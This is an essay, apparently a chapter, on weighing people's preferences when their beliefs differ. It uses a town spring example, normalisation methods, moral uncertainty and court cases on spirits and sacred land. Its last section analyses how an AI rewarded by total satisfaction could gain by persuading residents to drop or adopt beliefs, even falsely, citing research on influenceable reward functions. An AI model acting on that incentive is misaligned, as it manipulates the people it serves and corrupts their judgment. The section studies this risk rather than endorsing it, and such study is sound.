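Economists measure the strength of a preference by the gambles a person would accept. Ana's score of 8 for the weir means she finds it exactly as good as an 80% chance of no works and a 20% chance of the dam. Choices like this determine the proportions between her scores but not their size. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) points out that we can't tell from Alice's and Bob's preferences alone whether Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. In daily life we make rough comparisons by imagining ourselves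 in the other person's place. Chen can do this with Ana's thirst, but has never felt anything like the loss of a guardian spirit.

The same difficulty arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is true. A natural rule is to multiply each theory's rating of an option by the theory's probability and add the results, but this requires a common unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how hard it is to find one. Utilitarians count every year of a good life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who have had less. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. This is worth 9 to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to a prioritarian who takes the square root of a person's years. If we assume that the two theories attach the same importance to saving this patient, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units.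 But for a patient of 64, the prioritarian value is $\sqrt{73} - \sqrt{64}$, about 0.54, and the same assumption makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian units.

### Something that both people can measure

In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out what such a thing would have to be. It is a good, real or abstract, that can be added to any situation. Write $\varphi_t(x)$ for situation $x$ with $t$ more units of the good. The good supplies a common unit if, for every person $i$ and from any starting point,

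$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t.$$

Money does this for people whose other wishes don't depend on how rich they are.

Water might serve as the common unit in the town. By stipulation, Ana would score the options as Chen does if there were no spirit, so the dam's water is worth 10 points on her scale too. The spirit's safety is also worth 10 points to her, as much as the dam's whole supply. If she needs water as badly as Chen does, the original scores are already in a common unit, and the weir wins. But if she would give up five times that much water to keep the spirit safe, her scores measured in water become 0, 40 and 50, and the no-works option beats the weir by 60 to 57.

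MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour comparisons of this kind for moral theories. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value for both. Ana and Chen are in much the same position, since they agree about water and disagree about whether there is a spirit to protect.

The method may still give several answers. Ana and Chen both care about their health too, and a comparison based on illness might give a different rate from one based on water, just as the two patients gave different rates. A litre is also worth more in a drought, which violates the formula's condition. And Ana may refuse to value the spirit in litres, or give an enormous figure because she knows what the town will use it for. Caradonna and Raines find that, for people who maximise expected utility, summing Harsanyi's utilities, summing utilities scaled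 from 0 to 1 and using Nash's product all amount to adding comparable utilities in different units, so somebody still has to choose the unit.

### Scaling by range and by variance

*Normalisation* rescales everyone's scores with one rule, so there is no need to find a shared good. The simplest rule gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rule as a way to weigh moral theories fairly against each other. Adding up the rescaled scores gives relative utilitarianism.

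Variance scaling instead makes everyone's scores equally spread out. It subtracts each person's average from their scores, then divides by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. Ana's and Chen's standard deviations are both 4.32 and Ben's is 4.50, so Ben's points shrink slightly more than theirs.

| Scores | Dam | Weir | No works |
|---|---|---|---|
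| As given | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Ana's multiplied by 100 | 10 | 817 | 1,010 |
| Scaled by range | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Scaled by variance | −1.87 | 1.52 | 0.35 |

Under both kinds of scaling, multiplying Ana's scores by 100 changes nothing, and the weir wins.

Amartya Sen objected that equalising the range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the worst option and the average. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that a good rule should give everyone an equal say, and some rules don't. For example, equalising the gap between the average and the best option favours a theory on which a few options are terrible over its mirror image, on which a few are wonderful.

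They think range scaling fails the test too. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a view that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If we scale both theories by their range over everything that could happen, a lie is as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. Similarly, a resident who sorts every act into allowed and forbidden would have far more influence on ordinary decisions than one who recognizes many degrees in between. Variance scaling reduces this advantage, because scores at the two extremes have high variance and are scaled down more.

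MacAskill and his co-authors give two arguments for variance. The first treats a person's scores for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Somebody who gives every option the same score has no influence, so the distance from the nearest such point is a measure of influence. If $m$ is the person's average score, that distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_a (S_i(a) - m)^2},$$

which is proportional to the standard deviation. The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports range scaling.

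The other argument comes from voting theory. If we add a tiny amount of weight to one theory, knowing nothing about the rest, the chance that this switches the choice from option B to option A is proportional to the gap in value between them under that theory. The theory's gain from the switch is the same gap, so its expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between options is proportional to the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal expected gains from extra weight. This suits a town fairly well, since the added weight is like one more voter. But it assumes that we know nothing about the other voters. If most of the town wants the dam, equal variance won't give Ana an equal chance of affecting the result.

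Variance scaling also depends on how one counts the options. If the engineer adds three dam designs that everybody scores like the original, Chen's standard deviation falls to 3.65 while Ana's stays near 4.3, so Chen's points count about 17% more relative to hers. The weir still wins, but the near-copies have given Chen more influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would give every option a size, so that four versions of the dam together count as much as one, but somebody has to set the sizes.

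Designers of AI systems face the same choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder by a list of weights, scales each list to the same Euclidean length, and averages them. The paper notes that each list could instead be scaled to sum to one. Suppose one person cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting time. Survival then outweighs waiting time in the average by 2.4 to 1 with equal lengths and by 3 to 1 with equal sums.

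### Which options set the scale

So far the scales have depended only on the three options before the town. If the council drops the dam, which was already losing, Ana and Ben give the weir 0 and the no-works option 1, while Chen does the reverse. The no-works option then wins by two points to one. The weir had won only because the dam was on the list. With two options, any such scaling gives the same result as a majority vote.

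Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the council lists a quarry that would kill the spirit, scatter the bones and supply no water. Ana and Ben each score it −90, and Chen scores it 0. Ana's and Ben's ranges grow to 100 points, so rescaling pushes their scores for the other three options close together, and the totals become 2.8 for the dam, 2.77 for the weir and 2.0 for no works. The dam wins because of a quarry that everyone ranks below it, so a council that could choose the list freely could steer the result. Kenneth Arrow had noticed this weakness by 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024).

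The obvious remedy is to scale each person's preferences over a wider set of outcomes that stays the same from one decision to the next. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates the appeal of this remedy with a case from the economist Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under the first option and 1,000 under the second. The fifth child dies under the first option and recovers from an otherwise fatal illness under the second. If we scale over only these two options, the first wins by four to one. If the set also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for very little on their scales, and the second option wins.

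Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems about a group that maximises expected utility, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. If the group must also ignore people's views about unavailable options, it has to scale each person's utilities over the available options, and dropping one can then change the ranking of the rest. If dropping an option must instead never change that ranking, the group has to scale over every possible alternative.

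Philosophers also disagree about which set of options to use. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer all conceivable options, because this lets some decisions matter more to one theory than to another and avoids circular rankings. In the same year, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively preferred only the available options, because nobody can say where one option ranks among all conceivable ones.

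The wide set has a further problem when people have different world models. Suppose the AI asks each resident for the best and worst things they can conceive of. Ana and Ben name gaining and losing eternal salvation, which lie 1,000 points apart on their scales. Chen can think of nothing that matters more than the town's water, so Chen's range is still 10. Ana's and Ben's influence on the town's decision shrinks a hundredfold, and the dam wins by 1.0 to 0.82. The dam would win whenever their ranges were more than 8.5 times Chen's. A real Chen could presumably think of worse things than a drought, and if Chen's range were also 1,000, the weir would win again. Widening the list saved the sick child because all five children could die. Here, the outcomes that widen Ana's and Ben's ranges involve hidden variables that Chen's world model lacks, so Ana and Ben lose influence because they believe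 in those variables.

A fixed list of outcomes also underlies Brandl's version of relative utilitarianism. Brandl, in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, combines it with linear pooling. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility on the 0-to-1 scale, the score of an option is

$$W(a) = \sum_i E_{\bar P}\,[u_i \mid a], \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i P_i.$$

Brandl proves that this rule is the only one that meets six conditions, leaving aside groups whose members all have identical or opposite tastes. One condition concerns a member who had no preferences and then acquires some. If the group was indifferent between two options, and this member and the group agree about the probabilities, the group should adopt the member's new preference between the two. Yves Sprumont's alternative keeps each person's own probabilities, which amounts to scaling the own-model scores and then adding them.

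In the spring example, the weir wins narrowly under Brandl's rule, with 2.43 against 2.33 for the dam, as it does in the merged world model with averaged beliefs. Under Sprumont's rule the weir wins by a wider margin, with 2.5 against 2.0 for no works. Brandl's rule also needs the merged world model, so Ben has to give a probability for the spirit.

Brandl concedes that equal ranges are plausible only if the list includes everyone's best and worst possible outcomes. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who gave relative utilitarianism its best-known justification, wanted a list "limited only by feasibility and justice". But Chen thinks salvation isn't feasible, while for Ben it may be the most important thing that can happen to anyone. Deciding whether to list salvation means taking a side on the hidden variable, which adding own-model scores was supposed to avoid.

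### Heaven, hell and rebirth

Some beliefs imply infinite stakes. Suppose Ben believes that disturbing the graves would make the dead suffer forever, and scores that outcome at minus infinity. No amount of water for any number of people could then justify the dam. Ben's score would also rule out the weir, because he gives it a 10% chance of disturbing the graves, and a tenth of infinity is still infinite. If another resident scores the dam at plus infinity, believing that God grants heaven to those who bring water to the thirsty, the dam's total is undefined because it adds plus infinity to minus infinity.

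Giving Ben's belief a low probability in a merged world model doesn't help, since any probability above zero leaves the stakes infinite. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this the problem of *fanaticism*. In their example, Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected wrongness of lying outweighs the ten lives. Jacob Ross suggested that Doug should either accept this result or give the theory no more than an infinitesimal probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both options. If Doug gave the theory a probability of zero, no evidence could ever change his mind. If he accepted the result, he would have to apply the same reasoning to every act, and since every act has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, no act would have a defined expected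 value. They say that the problem also arises without moral uncertainty, for example with a possible heaven open only to churchgoers, and that nobody has solved it satisfactorily.

The conclusion also seems to depend on where we line up the scales. If Doug's theories give a life the same value, lying outweighs everything. If they treat a lie as equally bad, the absolutist's concern for lives becomes infinitely small, and the utilitarian reasons to save the ten keep their full weight. Similarly, if we line up Ben and Chen on the value of water, Ben's concern for souls would decide everything. If we line them up so that Chen's need for water ranks with Ben's fear for the dead, both would affect the decision. I see no neutral fact that settles which scaling is right, though the town has a good reason to prefer the one that still gives weight to Chen's need.

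The usual way to keep one person's stakes from swamping everyone else's is to put everybody's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Ben thinks disturbing the dead is so bad that he scores the dam −1,000,000, the weir −100,000 and no works 0. Scaling by range turns these scores into 0, 0.9 and 1, exactly as before. This also works for a resident who expects a thousand miserable rebirths to follow from flooding the graves, since a thousand lives is finite.

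Infinite stakes also need a limit, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn that limits make choices depend on the past and lead people near them to choose bizarrely. If Ben believes that wars have already disturbed millions of graves, his score may be so close to its lowest point that flooding one more burial ground barely changes it. Scaling his scores over every outcome he can conceive is no better, because dividing by an infinite range reduces all his finite concerns to zero. The same belief would therefore give Ben complete control of the town's decisions if the AI added raw scores, but no say in its ordinary business if the AI scaled them over all conceivable outcomes.

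### Equal treatment of persons

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge the objection that giving theories an equal say is misguided because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If lying matters enormously on one theory and slightly on another, our comparison should presumably reflect that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore deny that normalisation shows how theories really compare, and use it only when there is no real comparison. In their example, a utilitarian who counts only humans and one who also counts animals both value a world of 100 people at 100. Adding 800 animals raises the second utilitarian's figure to 500. Scaling both theories to the same range then cuts the value of the 100 people to 20 for the second utilitarian, although their view of people hasn't changed.

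Ana is in the second utilitarian's position. She needs water as much as Chen does and also cares about the spirit, so equal ranges can make her need for water count for less than his. That would be false as a description of how thirsty she is, but it is easier to defend as a way of dividing influence, because nobody gets more say by caring about more things. Equal ranges also protect the town from a *utility monster*, a person whose preferences are so strong that everyone else's hardly count. But they give a resident who scores the options 5.0, 5.1 and 5.0 as much say as Ana.

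Weighing people differs from weighing theories in other ways too. Sophie can give a theory little weight because she finds it implausible, but if a town gave Ana less than one person's weight because her neighbours found her beliefs implausible, it would be treating her as less than an equal. When Sophie follows one theory over another, she both decides and lives with the result. If the town floods the spring, Chen gets the water and Ana bears the loss, and adding up scores doesn't account for who lost earlier decisions.

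People, unlike theories, can also lie about their preferences. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalisation stops people from overshadowing others by reporting very high utilities. They can still misreport how much they value the options between their best and worst. If Ana claims that the weir is as bad as the dam, the weir's scaled total falls from 2.5 to 1.7, and her favourite, no works, wins with 2.0. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the research on variance, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is open to such lies unless it makes one party a dictator.

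A town could give its residents equal influence by scaling their own-model scores over the decisions it expects to make in the next ten years, for example. Everyone can check that list, and nobody has to decide whether salvation is feasible to write it. Ben could put most of his influence into the burial ground, leaving little for the bus timetable. The council could still add extra quarry decisions to the list, so the residents would have to agree on it before they knew which disputes were coming.

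The town may not need an exact exchange rate between people's points. If Ana's and Ben's points are worth the same, the weir wins whenever one of Chen's points is worth between 0.375 and 8.5 of theirs.

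## How courts treat spirits, deities and sacred places

Courts have often decided disputes like the one over the spring, and a judge who can't tell whether a spirit exists still has to rule. Judges usually look for another question they can answer from evidence, such as whether a person is honest, who has used a shrine, or who owns the land. They don't usually estimate a probability for the spirit, as a merged world model would.

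### Whether a person honestly believes

In the 1930s Guy Ballard, an American, taught that he was a divine messenger and could heal the incurable. After he died, prosecutors charged his widow, his son and others with using the post to collect money by making claims they knew were false. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the claims were true and decide only whether the defendants had honestly believed them. The jury convicted, and an appeal court thought the instruction was a mistake. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's approach. Justice William Douglas wrote that "men may believe what they cannot prove", and warned that a hostile jury could otherwise jail people for believing in the miracles of the New Testament.

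Justice Robert Jackson dissented and would have dropped the prosecution. He didn't think a jury could keep the two questions apart, because it is hard to show that people disbelieved what they preached without showing that nobody could believe it. The objection still has force, because jurors will find an unfamiliar belief harder to believe than one their neighbours hold.

The sincerity test has worked better when a believer wants an exemption. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry. When the foundry closed, his employer moved him to a department that built tank turrets, and he quit because his religion forbade him to make weapons. Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. Its highest court doubted that his belief was religious, since he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank, and a fellow Witness saw nothing wrong with the turrets. The U.S. Supreme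 Court reversed that decision in *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981). It held that judges should not call the line Thomas drew between steel and turrets unreasonable, or decide which of the two men understood their faith better. They needed to determine only whether he had quit because of an honest conviction that his religion forbade the work.

The court then weighed the pressure on Thomas to give up his faith against Indiana's reasons for refusing to pay. A state may override a sincere religious practice if it uses the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Indiana feared that many people would quit for personal reasons and drain the fund, but it had no evidence for this, so it lost and had to pay.

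The judges took Thomas's word for what his religion forbade, without translating his belief into other terms. They asked whether Thomas thought God forbids making turrets, instead of whether God does. Chen could likewise answer what Ana believes about the spirit. If a judge applied the rest of the test to the spring, the weir would have a good chance, since it supplies most of the water and, by Ana's account, is much less likely than the dam to drive out the spirit. The judge would still have to decide whether the town could do without the remaining water.

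### Deities, a river and a mountain as legal persons

Indian law treats Hindu deities much as it treats companies, which can own property and sue without being human beings. A consecrated idol can hold property, a manager called a *shebait* acts for it, and a worshipper can sue on its behalf if the manager fails to. In 1925 a Calcutta family disputed whether one member could move the family's idol to his own house when his turn came to worship it. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, held that the idol's will about its location deserved respect, and ordered the appointment of an impartial person to represent it.

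The most important recent case is the Ayodhya judgment, which five judges of India's Supreme Court issued unanimously in November 2019. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born on a site in Ayodhya where a mosque stood from the sixteenth century until a crowd demolished it in 1992. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits over the site included the deity Ram and the birthplace itself, both represented by a retired judge.

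The court accepted that the deity was a legal person but rejected the same claim for the land. It recognised deities for the practical reason that people give property for a religious purpose, and treating the idol as the owner protects that purpose when managers die or steal. If the land had been a legal person because it was divine, nobody else could ever have owned any of it, and the other side would have lost because of one group's faith before a judge heard the evidence.

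The judges therefore said that they would decide who had the better title from evidence, not faith. They found that Hindus had worshipped in the outer courtyard throughout, and that the Muslim parties hadn't proved that they alone possessed the inner one before 1857. A trust received the site to build a temple, and the Muslim parties received five acres elsewhere because the court found that the demolition was unlawful. The judges compared the two communities' use of the land, which both sides could investigate. But they explained why Ram can own property by referring to the intentions of donors and worshippers, and many worshippers would say that this leaves out the god.

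New Zealand's Parliament went further in adopting the believers' description. The Māori tribes of the Whanganui River had been going to court over its bed since 1938. The Te Awa Tupua Act 2017, which settled their claims, recognises the river from the mountains to the sea as an indivisible, living whole that includes "all its physical and metaphysical elements". It also makes the river a legal person, with two people to act on its behalf, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other laws must take its status and values into account.

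The Act also limits what this status changes. The government's parts of the riverbed now belong to the river, but private owners kept theirs, and the Act doesn't give the river or the tribes ownership of the water. A hydroelectric scheme kept diverting water from the headwaters. So the settlement combined the tribes' account of the river with existing property law, and where they conflicted, property rights mostly prevailed. The tribes gave up much of what they had claimed, but they negotiated the terms themselves, which the losing side in a lawsuit can't do.

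In 2025 Parliament made a similar settlement for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano that the Crown confiscated in 1865. The mountain and its neighbouring peaks are now one legal person, which owns the national park land. The local tribes and the Minister of Conservation each appoint four people to speak for it, and the public can still walk there.

Legal personality works only when details such as liability are settled. In 2017 the high court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things who would be liable when a river flooded, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

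If the town made the spring a legal person, Ana might choose one guardian and the council another. The guardians would still have to decide whether the spirit could tolerate a weir, and the council's guardian might not believe the spirit exists. Legal personhood gives someone the job of speaking for the spring and the power to go to court, but doesn't determine what that person should say.

### A sum of money for a spiritual loss

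Between 1980 and 1996, the government of Australia's Northern Territory made land grants and built public works in the town of Timber Creek. Fifty-three of these acts damaged or ended the *native title* of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples, meaning the rights they held under their own traditional laws, such as the rights to hunt and hold ceremonies. In *Griffiths v Northern Territory of Australia* (2019), the High Court of Australia decided for the first time how to calculate compensation for such losses.

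The court awarded the peoples about A\$320,000 for economic loss, plus about A\$910,000 in simple interest, and A\$1.3 million for cultural loss. The amount for economic loss, before interest, was half of the land's ordinary market value, because the peoples' rights had not allowed them to keep other people out.

The trial judge set the last amount after hearing the peoples' evidence about their spiritual connection to the country. Their traditions tell of ancestral beings whose journeys, known as *Dreamings*, cross the land, and the government had built water tanks on the path of the dingo Dreaming. The judge also considered that some works had spoiled places beyond their boundaries, that each one had reduced the area where people could exercise their rights, and that the loss would last for generations. The High Court agreed that he shouldn't treat each block of land separately. It compared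 the government's acts to holes punched in one large painting, which damage the whole picture.

No formula connects these findings to A\$1.3 million. The test was whether the Australian community would accept the amount as fair. The Human Rights Law Centre's *High Court Recognises Significance of Cultural and Spiritual Loss in Native Title* reports that the High Court cut the total award but rejected the governments' arguments against the amount for cultural loss. That amount was about twice the full market value of the land.

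Money gave the judges a common unit, which is hard to find for Ana and Chen. They didn't need to decide whether the dingo had travelled that way, because they measured the people's loss. But they based the amount on other Australians' sense of fairness, not on what the Ngaliwurru and Nungali would have accepted beforehand, and nobody had offered them that choice. The method compensates people after somebody else has made the decision, so a town that relied on it could flood any spring it could afford to pay for. If Ana believes that the spirit's home isn't hers to sell, a larger payment doesn't answer her objection.

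### Protecting worship but not the spirit

In the 1980s the United States Forest Service planned to complete a road through a national forest in California, near places where Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa people went to pray. A study it had commissioned found that the road would seriously and irreparably damage the sacred areas. In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that the road might make it practically impossible to practise the religion. But she reasoned that the road would not force anyone to act against their beliefs or penalise anyone for holding them, and that the government could not function if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs on "what is, after all, its land".

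Canada's highest court reached a similar result in a case about a spirit. The Ktunaxa people hold that Grizzly Bear Spirit lives in Qat'muk, a mountain area in British Columbia where a company wanted to build a ski resort. TheCourt.ca's *Ktunaxa Nation v British Columbia (Part 1)* (2017) summarises their claim that the resort would reduce the local bear population and drive the spirit away. The Ktunaxa negotiated over the plans for years before concluding that no permanent resort there could be acceptable, but the minister approved the project.

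In *Ktunaxa Nation v. British Columbia (Forests, Lands and Natural Resource Operations)* (2017), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the Ktunaxa's claim that a ski resort would violate their freedom of religion by driving Grizzly Bear Spirit from a valley. Seven held that this freedom protects believing in the spirit and worshipping, but not the spirit's presence in the valley. They feared that protecting the spirit would put people's deepest beliefs under judicial scrutiny, as the Law Times' *Minister's decision to approve ski resort not engaging First Nation's freedom* reports. The other two thought that this misunderstood the religion, and that the resort did infringe the Ktunaxa's freedom because prayers to the spirit would be empty if it left. They still upheld the minister's approval of the resort as proportionate, because the alternative would have let one group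 control the use of a large area of public land.

These two judges weighed the spirit's departure, as the Ktunaxa understood it, against the public's interest in the valley, as one might weigh Ana's own-model score against Chen's. The majority did not reach this weighing. Under its approach, the town could build the dam if it owned the spring, because Ana would still be free to believe in the spirit and pray to it.

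The dispute over Oak Flat in Arizona shows how much depends on this preliminary question. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025) sets out the facts in his dissent in *Apache Stronghold v. United States*. Western Apaches believe that the *Ga'an*, holy spirits who carry messages between them and the Creator, live at Oak Flat. They hold ceremonies there that cannot take place anywhere else, including one in which girls become women. In 2014 Congress ordered the government to exchange the land with a mining company, Resolution Copper, whose mine would leave a crater about 1.8 miles wide. The government rejected other ways of mining because they would reduce the amount of ore the company could profitably extract.

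By then Congress had passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, under which the federal government may not "substantially burden" religion except by the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. The government didn't dispute that the Apaches' beliefs were sincere. If the mine had counted as a substantial burden, the government would have had to meet that test, and the rejected mining methods would have become important evidence of whether a less restrictive means existed.

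In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states decided, by six votes to five, that the government does not substantially burden a religious practice by disposing of its own land, even if this prevents the practice. The majority accepted that preventing a practice normally counts as a substantial burden, but read *Lyng* as making an exception for such land. Gorsuch replied that the Act contains no such exception, and that the road in *Lyng* would not have destroyed the sacred places. He also pointed out that the law already restricts what the government can do with its property. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish. A biologist could show a judge the fish, unlike a spirit, but Gorsuch's point was only that Congress can protect what it likes.

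The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025. Another group of Apaches then sued, and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service* (2026). The judges acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice" but wrote that Congress had chosen to transfer the land. Valuers had to price both sides of the exchange, but the law did not provide for including the Ga'an in the valuation. One judge dissented in part, arguing that the government's valuers had left the copper out of the price of most of the land.

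The government announced on 16 March 2026 that it had completed the Oak Flat land exchange. Later that month, the Supreme Court refused an emergency request from Apache women and girls (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer*, 2026). On 29 September the appeals court declined to rehear the litigation. Judge Susan Graber wrote "We were wrong" about the way the court had handled the case, in an opinion that ten colleagues joined (Rickert, *Eleven Ninth Circuit Judges Urge Supreme Court to Protect Oak Flat*, 2026). The founder of Apache Stronghold intends to return to the Supreme Court. The appeals court's refusal doesn't settle the underlying lawsuit over the environmental review, which continues in a lower court (Center for Biological Diversity, *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer*, 2026).

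In these cases, ownership determines who gets their way if nobody can justify a change, as the fallback did in bargaining. The Apaches didn't choose that starting point. Oak Flat was part of their territory until the government forced them onto reservations in the nineteenth century.

### Evidence about a taniwha

In Māori tradition, a *taniwha* is a powerful being that lives in or near water and may protect or harm people. When the New Zealand government planned a prison at Ngāwhā, in the far north, some local Māori objected that the site lay in the domain of a taniwha called Takauere. The country's planning law, the Resource Management Act 1991, requires officials to provide for the relationship of Māori with their ancestral lands, waters and sacred places.

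The Environment Court heard evidence about Takauere in *Beadle v Minister of Corrections* (2002) and allowed the prison. It held that the Act protects people's relationship with a place, but not the domain of a spiritual or mythical being for its own sake. The High Court upheld the decision, and the prison opened in 2005. The Environment Court therefore treated the objectors' beliefs as evidence of their ties to the land and weighed those ties against the need for a prison, without counting harm to Takauere separately.

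In another case from 2002, *Ngati Hokopu v Whakatane District Council*, the same court listed what it would look for when people relied on spiritual values. It asked whether the values corresponded to physical features such as a rock or stream, whether people's explanations were consistent, how many people shared the belief, and whether it had been recorded before the dispute began, perhaps in a song or old court minutes.

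The last of these checks would help the town in the spring example, because Ana is unlikely to have invented the spirit to stop the dam if her grandmother's letters mention it. Counting believers is a more doubtful check. Thomas won although his fellow Witness disagreed with him, but under this list a belief held by only one person would carry less weight. A court may reasonably ask for more support when a belief would stop a public project than when it would cost an insurance fund a few weeks' payments. But asking for more support is hard on small communities that have lost much of their tradition, often because governments suppressed it.

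### Whether secular terms can be neutral

Critics object that these methods replace what the believer cares about with something else. Courts ask about Thomas's honesty, the purposes of Ram's worshippers, the distress of the peoples of Timber Creek, the Ktunaxa's freedom to pray or the objectors' ties to Ngāwhā. These are all facts about people, which somebody who doesn't believe in spirits can accept. Similarly, the survey participant's concern for an unborn child's soul became a card about religious adherence. In *Silencing the Qat'muk Grizzly Bear Spirit*, Laidlaw (2017) notes that the Canadian court let thirteen outside parties take part in the Ktunaxa case and asks who spoke for the spirit. An Indian court might have appointed somebody to do so. Courts would treat Marisol de la Cadena's earth beings the same way, since a planning court can record that people revere a mountain but not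 that the mountain is angry.

In his *Lyng* dissent, Justice William Brennan wrote that the majority had left the tribes only the freedom to believe that the government was destroying their religion. He wanted the government to show a compelling need whenever its plans threatened a practice central to a faith. O'Connor replied that judges would then have to decide which beliefs were central, and might have to tell believers that they had misunderstood their own religion. Two years earlier the court had ruled against a father who believed that the government's use of a Social Security number would harm his daughter's spirit. O'Connor saw no way to rank that harm below the harm from the road without ruling on whether the beliefs were true.

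The reply is strong but limited. A judge who could rule that a spirit lives in the valley could also rule that it doesn't, and most judges' world models are probably closer to Chen's than to Ana's. If courts ruled on theology, believers in minority religions would be the first to suffer.

A court can still give the loss some weight. The Australian judges measured a spiritual loss without deciding whether the dingo Dreaming was real, and American judges routinely ask whether the government could have used gentler means. Refusing to weigh the harm also favors whoever owns the land. The better argument for the majorities in *Lyng* and *Ktunaxa* is that if a sincere belief were enough to stop a project, any one person could block the use of any public land. That is a reason to let the public interest sometimes prevail, as the two Canadian judges did, but a court can do so while still counting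 the spirit's departure as a loss.

Legislatures and negotiators have more freedom than judges, because they can protect one place without making a general rule for every other place. Congress protected the forest around the Californian sites in 1990, and the government never finished the road. In 2020 the ski company gave up its rights in the valley in a deal funded by public and charitable money, and the Ktunaxa began planning a conservation area there. People supported that deal for the sake of the bears, the glaciers or the spirit, without having to agree on whether Grizzly Bear Spirit exists.

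## Why an AI might gain from changing what people believe

The deal that protected the Ktunaxa's valley didn't require anyone to change their mind about Grizzly Bear Spirit. An AI whose reward depends on people's total satisfaction could instead end such a dispute by talking one side out of its beliefs.

The total can't exceed what it would be if every person got their own favourite option:

$$\max_a \sum_i S_i(a) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_a S_i(a).$$

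The left side is the highest total that one shared choice can reach, and the right side is the sum of everyone's highest scores. The two are equal only when one option is everybody's favourite. In the spring example the two sides are 25 and 30, so the AI scores 5 points less because the residents disagree.

### Conversions in the spring example

As before, Ana and Ben would score the options as Chen does if they lost their beliefs, and Chen would score them as Ana does if convinced that the spirit exists.

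| Who changes their mind | Dam | Weir | No works | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Ana | 20 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Ben | 20 | 24 | 10 | 24 |
| Ana and Ben | 30 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Chen | 0 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The AI can reach 30 by persuading Ana and Ben that there is no spirit and that no souls suffer, and then building the dam. It can also reach 30 by persuading Chen that the spirit exists, and then building nothing. The second route requires changing only one person's mind, because Chen is in the minority.

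The AI gains by either route, regardless of whose beliefs are true. If the spirit and the souls are real, the first route harms them with everyone's approval. The second leaves the town short of water to protect things that may not exist. Even after Chen's conversion, the three have different world models, because Ben still believes in the souls but not the spirit. The AI can raise the total by making people's beliefs alike, but it only needs them to prefer the same option.

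The AI could also raise the weir's total to 28 by convincing Ana and Ben that the weir would disturb neither the spirit nor the dead, even if the AI knew nothing about the matter.

Scaling the scores doesn't remove the incentive. If everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, the best total still rises from 2.5 to 3 after either conversion.

However, the AI gains only if it changes people's beliefs enough. If Chen comes to give the spirit probability $q$, the no-works option totals $20 + 10q$, which beats 25 only when $q$ is above one half. If the AI instead lowers Ana's probability for the spirit and Ben's for the souls, the dam's total passes 25 only when those two probabilities add up to less than one half.

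### Reward functions that the AI can change

Most training methods treat a person's reward function as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reward functions that can change and that the AI can influence. In its model, $\theta$ is a person's *cognitive state*, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, and an action can alter $\theta$ as well as the world. The same person can therefore rate the same event differently after $\theta$ changes.

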